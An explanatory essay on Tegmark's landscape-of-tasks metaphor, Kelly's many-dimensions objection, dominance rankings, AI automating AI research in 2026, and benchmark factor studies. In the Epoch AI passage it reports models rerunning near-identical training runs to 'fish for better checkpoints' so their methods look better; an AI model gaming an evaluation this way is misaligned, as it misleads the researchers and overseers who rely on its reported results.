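# Tegmark's "landscape of tasks" and the objection that intelligence has many dimensions

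## The objection, and the landscape Tegmark took from Moravec

People often ask when machines will become smarter than humans. The question assumes that minds can be ranked by intelligence, and some critics reject that assumption. They argue that a mind is a bundle of separate abilities and that nobody has a principled way of adding them up. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Life 3.0* (2017), agrees that no single number measures intelligence, but he still holds that machines could come to match people at every task. He illustrates this with an image borrowed from the roboticist Hans Moravec, a landscape in which each place is a task and a rising sea, representing what machines can do, covers one place after another.

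### Kelly's objection

The technology writer Kevin Kelly put the critics' case bluntly in *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for WIRED in April 2017. Kelly (2017) lists Tegmark, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Sam Harris and Bill Gates among the people who think AI could very likely become so much smarter than humans that it takes their jobs and resources and humans go extinct. He counters the assumptions behind this fear with five "heresies". According to the first, intelligence has many dimensions, so it means nothing to call a machine "smarter than humans".

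In *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) replied to Kelly by name and separated this objection into two claims. The first, about minds, is that intelligence has many dimensions. The second, about words, is that if it does, nobody can meaningfully call a machine smarter than a human. One can accept the first claim and reject the second. CITP rejects the second outright and leaves open whether machine intelligence will always be a bundle of different abilities.

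In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the version of the essay on his site The Technium, Kelly complains that technical people draw intelligence as a line on a graph, as if it were loudness in decibels. His example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Such a line puts small animals near the bottom and people higher up, with machines about to pass them. Kelly compares this ranking to the old ladder of evolution, which he calls thoroughly unscientific. Every living species has about three billion years of unbroken reproduction behind it, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a human.

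He then invites the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla. He says zoologists have many measures for many kinds of animal cognition but no common one. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any human, but it is less intelligent than humans in other ways.

The comparison with evolution is weak, since two species can be equally evolved and still differ enormously in what they can work out. The list of animals is better evidence, but it only shows that nobody has a common scale for their intelligence. Kelly concedes that the animals might all have the same general intelligence and that no one can measure it.

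Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a stronger argument for the same conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, and it doesn't depend on gaps in zoology. To give a system a single score for general intelligence, someone would have to sort all cognitive tasks into types, decide how much each type counts, test the system on every type and combine the results. Each step involves a choice. A system might score 3.56 on one such model and something very different on another that is about as plausible, and we couldn't determine which weights were right by measuring more.

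The claim about minds holds up fairly well, but Kelly's own essay is the best evidence against the claim about words. He constantly compares minds: squirrels exceed humans at one kind of memory, a calculator is "a genius in math", and a search engine memorizes billions of web pages. He also predicts that AIs will exceed people in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". That prediction might turn out to be false, which is possible only if "do all we do better" means something. The CITP post makes the point with baseball. Playing center field takes running, throwing and hitting, and every major-league center fielder is far better at each of them than the CITP post's author, so we can say who is the better player without weighing running against throwing.

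That leaves the prediction, which Kelly supports partly from the history of machinery. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines as a class can outrun and outlift any individual human, yet no single machine can beat an average person at everything he or she does. He also relies on another of his heresies, that humans do not have general-purpose minds and AIs won't either. He thinks human minds are stuck in a corner of the space of all possible minds and are a very specific product of evolution on this planet. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) defends a similar view, that people are general only within the domains humans have access to. Kelly also cites an engineer's maxim that nobody can optimize every dimension at once, and concludes that a mind that does everything will lose to specialized ones.

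The maxim may well be true, but it compares a general machine with specialized machines, and Kelly needs a reason why a general machine should lose to people. People make the same tradeoffs, with brains of limited size and limited energy. Another reply to Kelly, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, makes a similar argument, that the tradeoffs constraining human cognition do not limit artificial minds.

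### Tegmark's definition

*Life 3.0* came out in August 2017, four months after Kelly's essay. In discussing what intelligence is, the book addresses the substance of the objection without naming Kelly, so it would be a mistake to read the two texts as an exchange.

Tegmark begins with a symposium of the Swedish Nobel Foundation, where a panel of leading AI researchers argued at length over how to define intelligence and failed to agree. He defines it as the "ability to accomplish complex goals". His definition is deliberately broad, so that it covers kinds of intelligence that do not exist yet. He also wants it to include the rival definitions, so he counts understanding, learning, problem solving and even self-awareness as complex goals that somebody might have.

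"Complex" is also deliberately vague. A newborn cannot speak and a radio host can, but a toddler who knows ten words is somewhere in between. Tegmark sees little point in drawing a line there and would rather measure the degree of ability. It also doesn't matter to him whether the goals are good or whose they are. Someone who is very good at hurting people counts as intelligent, and so does a robot that looks up recipes, buys the ingredients and cooks an Italian dinner because its owner asked for one.

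Under this definition, Tegmark agrees with Kelly that intelligence has many dimensions. If there are many possible goals, there are many possible types of intelligence, so he concludes that it makes no sense to rate humans, animals or machines by a single number such as an IQ. He does allow ranking by dominance, in which one system is at least as good as another at every goal and better at one or more.

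Tegmark describes intelligence as a spectrum of abilities across all goals, which can be narrow or broad, rather than as a single number. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was narrow. Despite its hardware, it couldn't have beaten a four-year-old at tic-tac-toe. Google DeepMind's DQN was slightly broader because it could play dozens of vintage Atari games at human level or better. Given enough training time, a healthy child can get fairly good at any game, language, sport or vocation. Tegmark called human intelligence "uniquely broad" so far. He uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that can accomplish any goal at least as well as humans.

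A child's abilities may be less broad than they seem, because humans devised games, languages, sports and vocations for other humans. This is roughly Kelly's complaint. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people cannot detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. These limits matter less for Tegmark's purposes than they might seem to, because his AGI only has to do as well as humans, which is a very low standard on tasks that humans do very badly.

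### Moravec's flood

The landscape comes from the end of *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). Moravec estimated that a robot vision program would need about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to match the human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole of human behavior would take roughly 100 million MIPS. He expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

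Moravec wrote that computers are universal machines whose potential "extends uniformly over a boundless expanse of tasks". Human potential, he wrote, is strong in areas that have long mattered for survival and weak in those far removed from them. He pictured this as a "landscape of human competence", with arithmetic and rote memorization in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the high peaks. We all live on the mountaintops, he wrote, but reaching the rest of the terrain takes great effort, and only a few people work each patch of it.

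Moravec compared improving computers to water slowly flooding this landscape. Half a century earlier the water had begun to drown the lowlands, driving out human calculators and record clerks, and now it had reached the foothills. Kasparov had just lost to Deep Blue, which was worth 3 million MIPS at chess but only a thousand at anything else, a first sign that computers need not be equally capable at every task. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP, running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, had found a proof of a conjecture by Herbert Robbins that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. Moravec wrote that at the present rate the peaks too would be submerged within another half century, by about 2048, and he proposed building arks. He expected that machines would then be able to interact as intelligently as any human on any subject.

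Oddly, walking is high in this landscape and arithmetic is low. Moravec had made the underlying observation, now called Moravec's paradox, ten years earlier in his book *Mind Children*. *To study the phenomenon of the Moravec's Paradox* (2010) quotes him as saying that computers can fairly easily show "adult level performance on intelligence tests or playing checkers", but that it is difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

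Tegmark's example is multiplying 314,159 by 271,828, which feels much harder than recognizing a friend in a photo. Yet computers surpassed people at arithmetic before Tegmark was born, while human-level image recognition had only recently become possible when he wrote. He argues that seeing and moving feel easy because the brain devotes more than a quarter of itself to customized hardware for them. Moravec rates the brain at 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), but he estimates that a person using it for general-purpose calculation manages less than one instruction per second.

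The pattern has held up as a rough rule. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, writes that a task's difficulty for humans correlates at best weakly with its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but software did not match people at picking out each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

### What the height stands for

Tegmark quotes Moravec's passage at length and says he loves the metaphor. He also omits a sentence from the middle, without an ellipsis, about everybody living on the mountaintops. That sentence shows most clearly that height in Moravec's terrain is human competence, since people live on the peaks because they are most competent there. All the unevenness of the terrain comes from differences in our competence across tasks. The water is flat because computers, Moravec says, have uniform potential, and it covers a task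 when machines outperform us at it.

In the caption to Tegmark's drawing, by contrast, "elevation represents difficulty for computers", and sea level represents what computers can do. This definition no longer refers to humans, and the terrain is uneven because some tasks are harder for machines than others. The definition is incomplete, because a task has no definite difficulty until someone specifies how well the machine must do it. Making legal chess moves is easy for a computer, but beating Kasparov took until 1997.

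Tegmark closed the gap in a 2018 TED talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, where he describes a "landscape of tasks" in which elevation represents how hard it is for AI to do each task "at human level". AGI is reached when the sea has flooded everything. The book also adds a critical sea level, absent from Moravec's passage, at which machines become able to design AI. Machines can then take over from humans the work of improving machines, potentially making the water rise much faster.

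For the tasks Moravec named, the choice of height makes little difference, since arithmetic is low and social interaction is high on any of these definitions. The definitions differ on tasks that neither people nor computers can do, such as finding the two large primes whose product is a given thousand-digit number. For Moravec this task lies at the bottom of the lowlands, because people cannot do it. It is also low by the TED talk's definition, because a machine that fails at it does as well as a human. By the caption in *Life 3.0* it is a high peak, because computers cannot do it. That peak would stay above water even if machines matched people at every task, so the talk's definition is the one that fits what Tegmark means by AGI.

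## Tegmark's reply step by step

With height defined as how hard it is for a machine to do a task at human level, Tegmark can use the flood to answer the objection that "smarter than humans" means nothing. His reply has four steps, though he doesn't number them. He gives up the single scale of intelligence, keeps a weaker way of ranking, uses that ranking to explain what it would mean for machines to match people at everything, and then suggests how machines might get there.

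### Giving up the single number

In a footnote to *Life 3.0*, Tegmark asks the reader to imagine someone claiming that an "athletic quotient", or AQ, measures Olympic ability, so whoever has the highest AQ would win gold in every event. Nobody would believe this, and he thinks the idea of measuring intelligence with a single number deserves the same disbelief.

The footnote is a little unfair to IQ testing. Psychologists who use IQ claim only that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, not that the top scorer will win at everything, and something similar may be true of athletes. But the footnote does show that one number can't replace the list of results. Decathlon officials can give each athlete a single total only because they have agreed on a table of points for each jump, throw and run, and a different table might produce a different winner.

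In the main text, Tegmark asks which is more intelligent, a program that can only play chess or one that can only play Go. He says there is no sensible answer, because the two are good at different things. One could compare how far each program is ahead of the best human player, or how many possible positions each game has, but nothing in his definition of intelligence favors either measure.

### What can still be ranked

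Tegmark still allows some comparisons. A third program would count as more intelligent than both of these if it dominated them. The table below illustrates dominance with hypothetical scores out of 10 for a chess program A, a Go program B, two broader programs C and D, and a human. The last two columns give averages, first with equal weights and then with half the weight on conversation and a quarter on each game.

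| | Chess | Go | Conversation | Equal weights | Half on conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 1 | 3.67 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 1 | 3.67 | 3 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 2 | 6.67 | 5.5 |
| Human | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 6.5 |
| D | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

C dominates A because it ties at chess and wins at the rest, and it dominates B in the same way. Dominating both doesn't require a breakthrough, since a programmer could do it by putting A and B in one package that sends each game to the right program. C and the human are incomparable because C is better at the games and the human is better at conversation. D dominates all the others in the table.

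An average always produces a ranking, but the ranking depends on the weights. With equal weights C beats the human by 6.67 to 6, and with half the weight on conversation the human wins by 6.5 to 5.5. C is 4 points ahead at each game and 6 points behind at conversation, so if conversation has weight *w*, C's lead is 4(1 − *w*) − 6*w*, or 4 − 10*w*. The human wins when *w* is above 0.4. Whether *w* should be 0.3 or 0.5 depends on what we want C and the human for, so we can't settle it by testing them further.

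Dominance is the part of the ranking that doesn't depend on the choice of weights. If one system is at least as good as another at every task and better at one, it has the higher average under any weights, as long as every task has some weight. If it is worse at even one task, putting nearly all the weight on that task reverses the result. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint that nobody can find the right weights is therefore a good objection to a general intelligence score, but it doesn't apply to dominance.

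Dominance doesn't depend on the units either. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, the way every degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. Averaging requires something like such a scale. If we doubled all the conversation scores in the table, the human would have a higher average than C even with equal weights, 8.67 to 7.33. Dominance only requires us to know which of two performances is better, but it often gives no answer, as with C and the human.

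The post on Princeton's CITP blog gives Kelly the same answer, using the example of a baseball center fielder. The post is probably by the computer scientist Ed Felten, since a reader's comment addresses the author as "Ed". It compares component skills and refers to superiority in every one, whereas Tegmark compares goals and allows ties. Another reader objected that we know fairly well which skills make up center fielding, and asked whether we understand intelligence as well. This is a problem for any comparison by skills, because somebody has to decide which skills to include.

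Tegmark's version avoids that problem because it depends only on how well a system does at each goal, not on what goes on inside it. But the list of possible goals is endless, so no amount of testing can completely establish that a machine dominates people, although a single task at which people do better would refute the claim. This is a practical limit on what we could know, and many meaningful scientific claims share it.

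### Every task under water

AGI, in Tegmark's sense, is the full flood, with every task submerged. Strictly speaking, this only requires machines to match humans at every task. But computers passed us at arithmetic long ago, so a machine that kept that advantage and matched us at everything else would dominate us. This justifies the remark in Tegmark's 2018 TED talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, that AGI is "by definition smarter than us". The phrase "smarter than humans" has a meaning without a single scale, because D is smarter than the human however much weight one gives to chess.

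The idea is much older than Kelly's essay. Tegmark quotes the British mathematician Irving Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". By this definition, the machine must dominate even the cleverest person by a wide margin. Tegmark's phrase "at least as well as humans" is vaguer about which humans the machine must match. If it refers to an ordinary adult, AGI could still be worse than specialists in many fields. If it refers to the best person at each task, the human row in the table doesn't describe any single person, and a machine that dominated it would dominate every individual.

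"Any goal" also needs to be narrowed. A machine can't win an Olympic marathon under rules that admit only human runners, however fast it is. If the landscape included tasks like this, a few peaks would stay dry forever for reasons unrelated to ability.

In the TED talk, Tegmark remarks that people who say there will always be jobs that humans can do better than machines "are simply saying that we'll never get AGI". He is right, as long as "better" refers to the quality of the work, because any such job would be a peak that stays dry, and AGI would flood the whole landscape. The claim about jobs is therefore a strong prediction about technology, and anyone who makes it should give a reason. Whether people will have jobs is a separate question. Tegmark allows that we might choose to keep some human jobs after AGI, and a patient might well prefer a human nurse to a machine that does the work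 equally well.

Tegmark also accuses some critics of moving the goalposts. He lists a dozen things machines were good or excellent at by 2017, including arithmetic, Go, translation and cancer diagnosis, and predicts that some critics will scoff that none of it is real intelligence. These critics in effect define intelligence as whatever machines can't yet do, just as people used to argue that Go and image captioning should count when machines couldn't do them. By that definition, if machines could do everything, nothing would be intelligent, not even humans, which can't be right.

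The charge is fair against anyone who argues this way, but Tegmark names nobody, and it doesn't fit Kelly, who calls a calculator a genius in math. Critics can also have a good reason to drop a test after a machine passes it. Chess looked like a sign of general ability because people who excel at it are usually able in other ways. Deep Blue then won at chess but could do almost nothing else, which showed that chess is a poor test of breadth. Tegmark's own distinction between narrow and broad intelligence depends on the same observation.

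So far the argument rests almost entirely on definitions, which are enough to refute Kelly's claim about words but give no reason to expect that anyone will ever build D. The same limit applies to the CITP post's point that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's heresies were true, since it only has to outperform us. The post's author still finds it "almost certain" that machines will eventually surpass us, and expects this to happen gradually, in more and more dimensions.

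Tegmark is more cautious and says that machines may "never" outcompete us at all cognitive tasks. He still takes seriously the possibility that they will, because matter doesn't have to be alive to remember, compute and learn. He also cites a calculation by his MIT colleague Seth Lloyd that physics allows a clump of matter to do 10<sup>33</sup> times as much computing as the best technology of the time. This makes it hard to believe that a law of nature prevents machines from mastering the tasks they find hardest, but it doesn't show how they would come to master them.

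### Machines that raise the sea

Machines might do it themselves. In the story that opens *Life 3.0*, a company team builds an AI called Prometheus. Prometheus lags far behind people in social skills, but the team has pushed hard to make it extraordinary at programming AI systems. At launch on a Friday morning, it is slightly worse at this than its makers but vastly faster. It finishes its first redesign of itself by 10 a.m. and reaches version 10 by nightfall. The team expects it to teach itself all the other human skills it needs.

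In the book, Tegmark marks a tipping point on the landscape where machines become able to design AI. In the TED talk he puts it later, saying that if the water reaches AGI, AI rather than humans will mainly drive further progress. This is a safer claim, because machines that can do everything can also do AI research. But it can't explain how the water reached the peaks, because they are already covered by then. The book's tipping point could explain it, since machines might pass that point while much of the land was still dry. That explanation assumes, however, that a system good at designing AI can become good at everything else.

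Tegmark supports the premise with an analogy. Alan Turing proved that any computer with a certain minimum set of operations can be programmed to do whatever any other computer can do, given enough time and memory. Phones and laptops meet this requirement. By analogy, Tegmark calls the threshold for AI design the threshold for "universal intelligence". He argues that a system above it can, given enough time and resources, make itself as good as any other intelligent entity at any goal, for example by acquiring better social skills.

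Tegmark's analogy with Turing's proof is weaker than it looks. The proof shows how a universal machine can imitate another machine step by step, but the universal machine must first be given a description of the other one. An AI without social skills has no description of a socially skilled AI to copy. The problem is to find one, and Tegmark gives no method for that. He introduces the idea only as something he likes to think.

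The claim also depends on the words "given enough time and resources." With no limit on either, a laptop could run any program, including whatever program would make a brilliant diplomat. The claim is interesting only if the time and resources are reasonable, and Turing's theorem doesn't cover that. In the same chapter, Tegmark gives an example of the difference between what is possible and what is practical. A neural network with a single layer can multiply *n* numbers, but it needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> neurons, whereas a network with many layers needs only about 4*n*. For twenty numbers, that is about a million neurons against 80.

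Humans can already design AI, but after about seventy years of doing so they have not made themselves as good as computers at arithmetic. Tegmark could fairly reply that people work slowly and can't rewrite their own brains, but then speed and self-modification would support the conclusion, rather than universality.

Without Turing, the premise is an empirical guess, though not a bad one. AI designers often build systems that outperform them at a task. Tegmark describes a Google DeepMind AI that learned the Atari game Breakout and found that it could score very fast by drilling a hole through the left side of the wall and bouncing the ball around behind it. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis told him that the programmers hadn't known this trick. The same AI learned to outplay human testers at 29 of 49 games. A machine that could invent learning methods this general would have a way to learn many tasks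 that it couldn't do at first.

### AI research in 2026

By 2026 machines were doing part of this work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published that September, estimates how much AI research and development (R&D) AI itself performs. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic's Claude models led about 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means roughly that Claude does most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Claude collaborated or led on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

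The estimate starts from about 15,000 tasks in the company's internal records for July. Claude investigated how people carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the level of automation, so one Claude model was in effect grading another. The share of tasks also doesn't measure the share of progress, because the remaining 74% may well include the most important decisions.

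Outsiders can't easily check this. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR studied Anthropic's research from inside the company. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The research institute Epoch AI tested something closer to what Prometheus does in the story (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked two models to invent a new technique for improving a language model after its main training, and compared the results with SDPO, a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, and 15% after an adjustment for slower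 training. Claude Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still failed to match it fully. To Owen and Bye, this suggests that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as having them. Their evidence comes from one task and one human paper, and they also say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), a November benchmark, similarly reports that five models fell below the target on 25 machine-learning research challenges.

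Anthropic's figure and Epoch's result are compatible. Claude's 26% consists of tasks within projects that people supervised, while Epoch's models had to handle a project from the first idea to the final result. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly distinguishes tasks where success is easy to verify, on which agents now make progress, from the more open-ended work also involved in research. Epoch AI has divided AI R&D into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. On Tegmark's landscape, then, the tasks of AI design lie at different heights, and the water can cover many of them without covering the rest.

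That makes a single tipping point less likely, because the tasks machines haven't taken over limit how fast the whole can go. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If machines do a fraction *p* of the work instantly and the rest goes no faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*). That factor is 1.35 for 26% of the working time, and only 10 even for 90%. Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, so the real speedup could be larger than 1.35. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, from June 2026, describes an example of this limit inside the company, where people could no longer review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

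Prometheus went from slightly worse than its makers to far beyond them in a day. At Anthropic, people and machines have been improving the machines together for months, and the machines' share of the work is growing quickly. Nobody has shown how fast AI's abilities would grow if machines took over the remaining tasks. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warn in *When AI Builds AI* that it may be difficult to detect an "intelligence explosion" in advance or to rule one out. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report from METR's tests of public models that abilities relevant to AI R&D are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

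## Whether AI capability has one sea level

Tegmark rejects a single number for intelligence, but he uses a single sea level to describe what machines can do. If one level is enough to describe this, machines at least have something close to the general scale he rejects. Whether one level is enough depends on what the water stands for and how real AI systems differ from each other.

### Nested sets

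Suppose every task *t* has a height *h*(*t*), every machine has a level *s*, and a machine can do a task exactly when *s* ≥ *h*(*t*). A machine at level 3 can do every task of height 3 or less. A machine at level 5 can do all of those, plus any tasks with heights above 3 and up to 5. The stronger machine can always do everything the weaker one can, so any two machines are comparable.

Conversely, if the task sets of a group of machines are all nested, we can order the machines from the smallest set to the largest and define a task's height as the position of the first machine that can do it. So machines share one scale of levels exactly when their abilities are nested, and we can check whether they are.

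If AI capability had one sea level, a program that could do one task could also do every lower task. Tegmark's chess-only and Go-only programs don't fit this. Whichever game is ranked higher, the program that plays it should also be able to play the other, and it can't.

The obvious way to keep a single sea level is to define it as what all machines can do between them, so that a task is submerged as soon as any machine can do it. This fits Tegmark's wording, since his sea level is what "computers" or "AI" can do, not what one program can do. But the sea then has a single level by definition, because a task's height just records how late machines reached it. The landscape is predictive only if someone fixes the heights in advance, as Moravec did when he placed chess below social interaction.

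A drawback of the repair is that the whole landscape can be under water when no single system comes near AGI. This would happen if a thousand programs each matched people at a different one of a thousand tasks and were hopeless at the other 999. Having a machine for every task doesn't imply having one machine that can do every task, and Kelly predicts that the first will happen without the second. Moravec treats the first as implying the second when he expects the full flood to bring machines as intelligent as any human on any subject.

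Packaging the programs together works for chess and Go, but it is harder here because much human work mixes abilities. A doctor giving bad news has to get the diagnosis right and notice how much the patient wants to hear in the same conversation. If the landscape includes mixed tasks like this, and also the task of handling whatever comes up next, then flooding all of it requires a system that can do everything, even if that system is a bundle of programs inside. Tegmark can include these tasks because his AGI has to accomplish "any goal", although Moravec's map labels only a handful of tasks.

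### Moravec's reason for level water

Moravec thought the water was level because computers are universal machines. But universality concerns which programs a computer can run, not how long they take or whether anyone can find them, so it supports his claim no better than it supported Tegmark's analogy with Turing's proof.

Moravec acknowledges that a universal machine may need ten or more times the resources of a specialized one. He also had a good candidate for height, which was computing power. From thirty years of work on computer vision, he estimated that 1 MIPS is enough to track a white line, 100 MIPS to follow a road and 10,000 MIPS to find three-dimensional objects in clutter. The sets are nested on this scale, since a computer with more speed and memory can run whatever a smaller one can.

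But this only shows that the sets of tasks computers could do are nested. Their actual abilities depend on their programs and, today, on what their developers trained them for. With identical hardware, one team can build a chess program and another a Go program.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two ways in which AI systems could still improve at everything together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve performance on all of them at once. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want many of them, so developers work on each one. Test scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent one, the abilities would stop improving together if developers stopped working on some of them.

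The history of AI has examples of both narrow and broad capability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text and went on to beat specialized programs at many language tasks.

In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a review of *Life 3.0*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that Tegmark's self-improving AI could get better in the abstract and then quickly learn any particular skill. Hanson writes that human students mostly learn specific skills and often can't apply them even to a slightly different exam question. This observation is a fair reason to want evidence for the deep world, though machines don't have to learn the way students do.

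### One component in the test scores

Since 1904, psychologists have answered a similar question about people by looking at how test scores vary together. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) does the same with language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of questions) as a test.

His method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, called the first component. The share of variance it explains measures how much of the difference between models a single number can reproduce. That share is 20% for five uncorrelated tests and 100% if all five rank and space the models identically. When every pair of *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, the share is (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*.

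Krakauer finds a share of 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. He writes that the figure is typically 40–60% in humans. Much of this apparently strong evidence for one sea level may come from comparing old models with new ones.

In an example with four imaginary models, one of last year's models scores 20 on coding and 30 on law, and the other scores 30 on coding and 20 on law. One of this year's scores 60 on coding and 70 on law, and the other scores 70 on coding and 60 on law. Within each year, the model that is better at coding is worse at law. But the gains on both tests between years hide this tradeoff when all four models are analyzed together. The correlation between coding and law is then 0.88, and the first principal component explains 94% of the variance.

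To remove this effect, Krakauer fits a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyzes how far each model lies above or below it. The average correlation drops to 0.71 and the first component's share to 77%, which is still very high. He also looks separately at models released close together:

| Release period | Share on four benchmarks | Share on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
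| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| After September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | too few models |

Krakauer's explanation is that AI companies first followed the same recipe of bigger models and more data, and later began to specialize. He acknowledges that four models are far too few to confirm a split after September 2024. The earlier drop from 92% to 77% rests on seven models per period, which is still very few. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between those two periods. As models approach full marks, they differ less in overall ability, so the first component's share can fall even if no company specializes.

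He also infers tradeoffs from the correlations between benchmarks that remain after he removes the first component, which average −0.24. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the component. Each model's five remainders must therefore add up to roughly zero, so if one is above zero, the others must be below it on average, and with five tests that alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The grouping of the benchmarks is more informative. Competition mathematics still goes together with graduate-level science, and coding goes together with grade-school arithmetic.

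### Larger studies

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed a much larger set of scores from July 2026, covering 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting, such as how long it may reason. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Among those 96, the first component explains 79.4% of the variance, and a comparison with random data supports keeping only one factor.

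Release date accounts for about half the variation in that factor. When Zhu adjusts for it, the main factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance falls from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this change is wide, from a rise of 5 points to a drop of 33. The adjustment also removes real progress, because newer models are better.

Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks that imitate paid work, a simple average of the others accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. The improvement was small and reversed under a different family of prediction methods, so a single number seems to lose only a little information.

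*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result, with one factor explaining 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Both studies used the leaderboard of the testing company Artificial Analysis, so this isn't independent confirmation. Other studies have found more factors. Zhu cites a study of 29 models that found three and one of 60 models that found eight, and notes that the count depends heavily on the rule for deciding when to stop adding factors.

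Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers went further and built the sea-level model itself. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model *m* a capability *C<sub>m</sub>* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D<sub>b</sub>*, and predict the score as

score = σ(*α<sub>b</sub>*(*C<sub>m</sub>* − *D<sub>b</sub>*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The number *α<sub>b</sub>* sets how steep the curve is. If it is very large, models go from 0% to 100% almost at once as they pass the benchmark's difficulty, and we are back to *s* ≥ *h*(*t*). Otherwise the shoreline is a gentle beach, with many tasks partly under water.

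They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't really capture a model's capabilities, and the prediction errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

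Epoch AI calls this second, smaller dimension "Claudiness" and takes it as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic has worked especially hard on coding. The differences are modest. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), two recent Claude models had mathematics scores within one point of their general scores, on a scale where the best score Epoch AI tracks has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

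So one sea level is a good approximation for language models, but these studies left out the machines most likely to deviate from it. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has at least four benchmark results, which would exclude a chess program, and it warns that highly specialized models may score low. The finding that abilities are nearly nested comes from systems designed to be good at everything.

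We also can't locate human level from these scores. For Epoch AI, as in the caption in *Life 3.0*, a task's difficulty is how hard it is for AI models in general, not how hard it is for them to match people. A single factor among machines doesn't mean that machines and people find the same things hard. The neuropsychological study gave ten models and a few people three tests, including one that requires searching boxes while remembering which ones are already used up. People mainly had trouble remembering, while models had trouble using information in front of them. For eight of the ten models, the test versions that people found harder were not the ones the model found harder.

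### Two kinds of tide

Benchmarks are also a narrow sample of tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) instead tested 41 language models on 6,648 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalog of occupations. They collected over 60,000 ratings from people with experience of the work. Raters judged about 60% of the answers good enough to use without edits.

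Success depended surprisingly little on how long a task takes a person. The success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that were ten times as long. Models released in 2025 did better than those from 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount at every task length.

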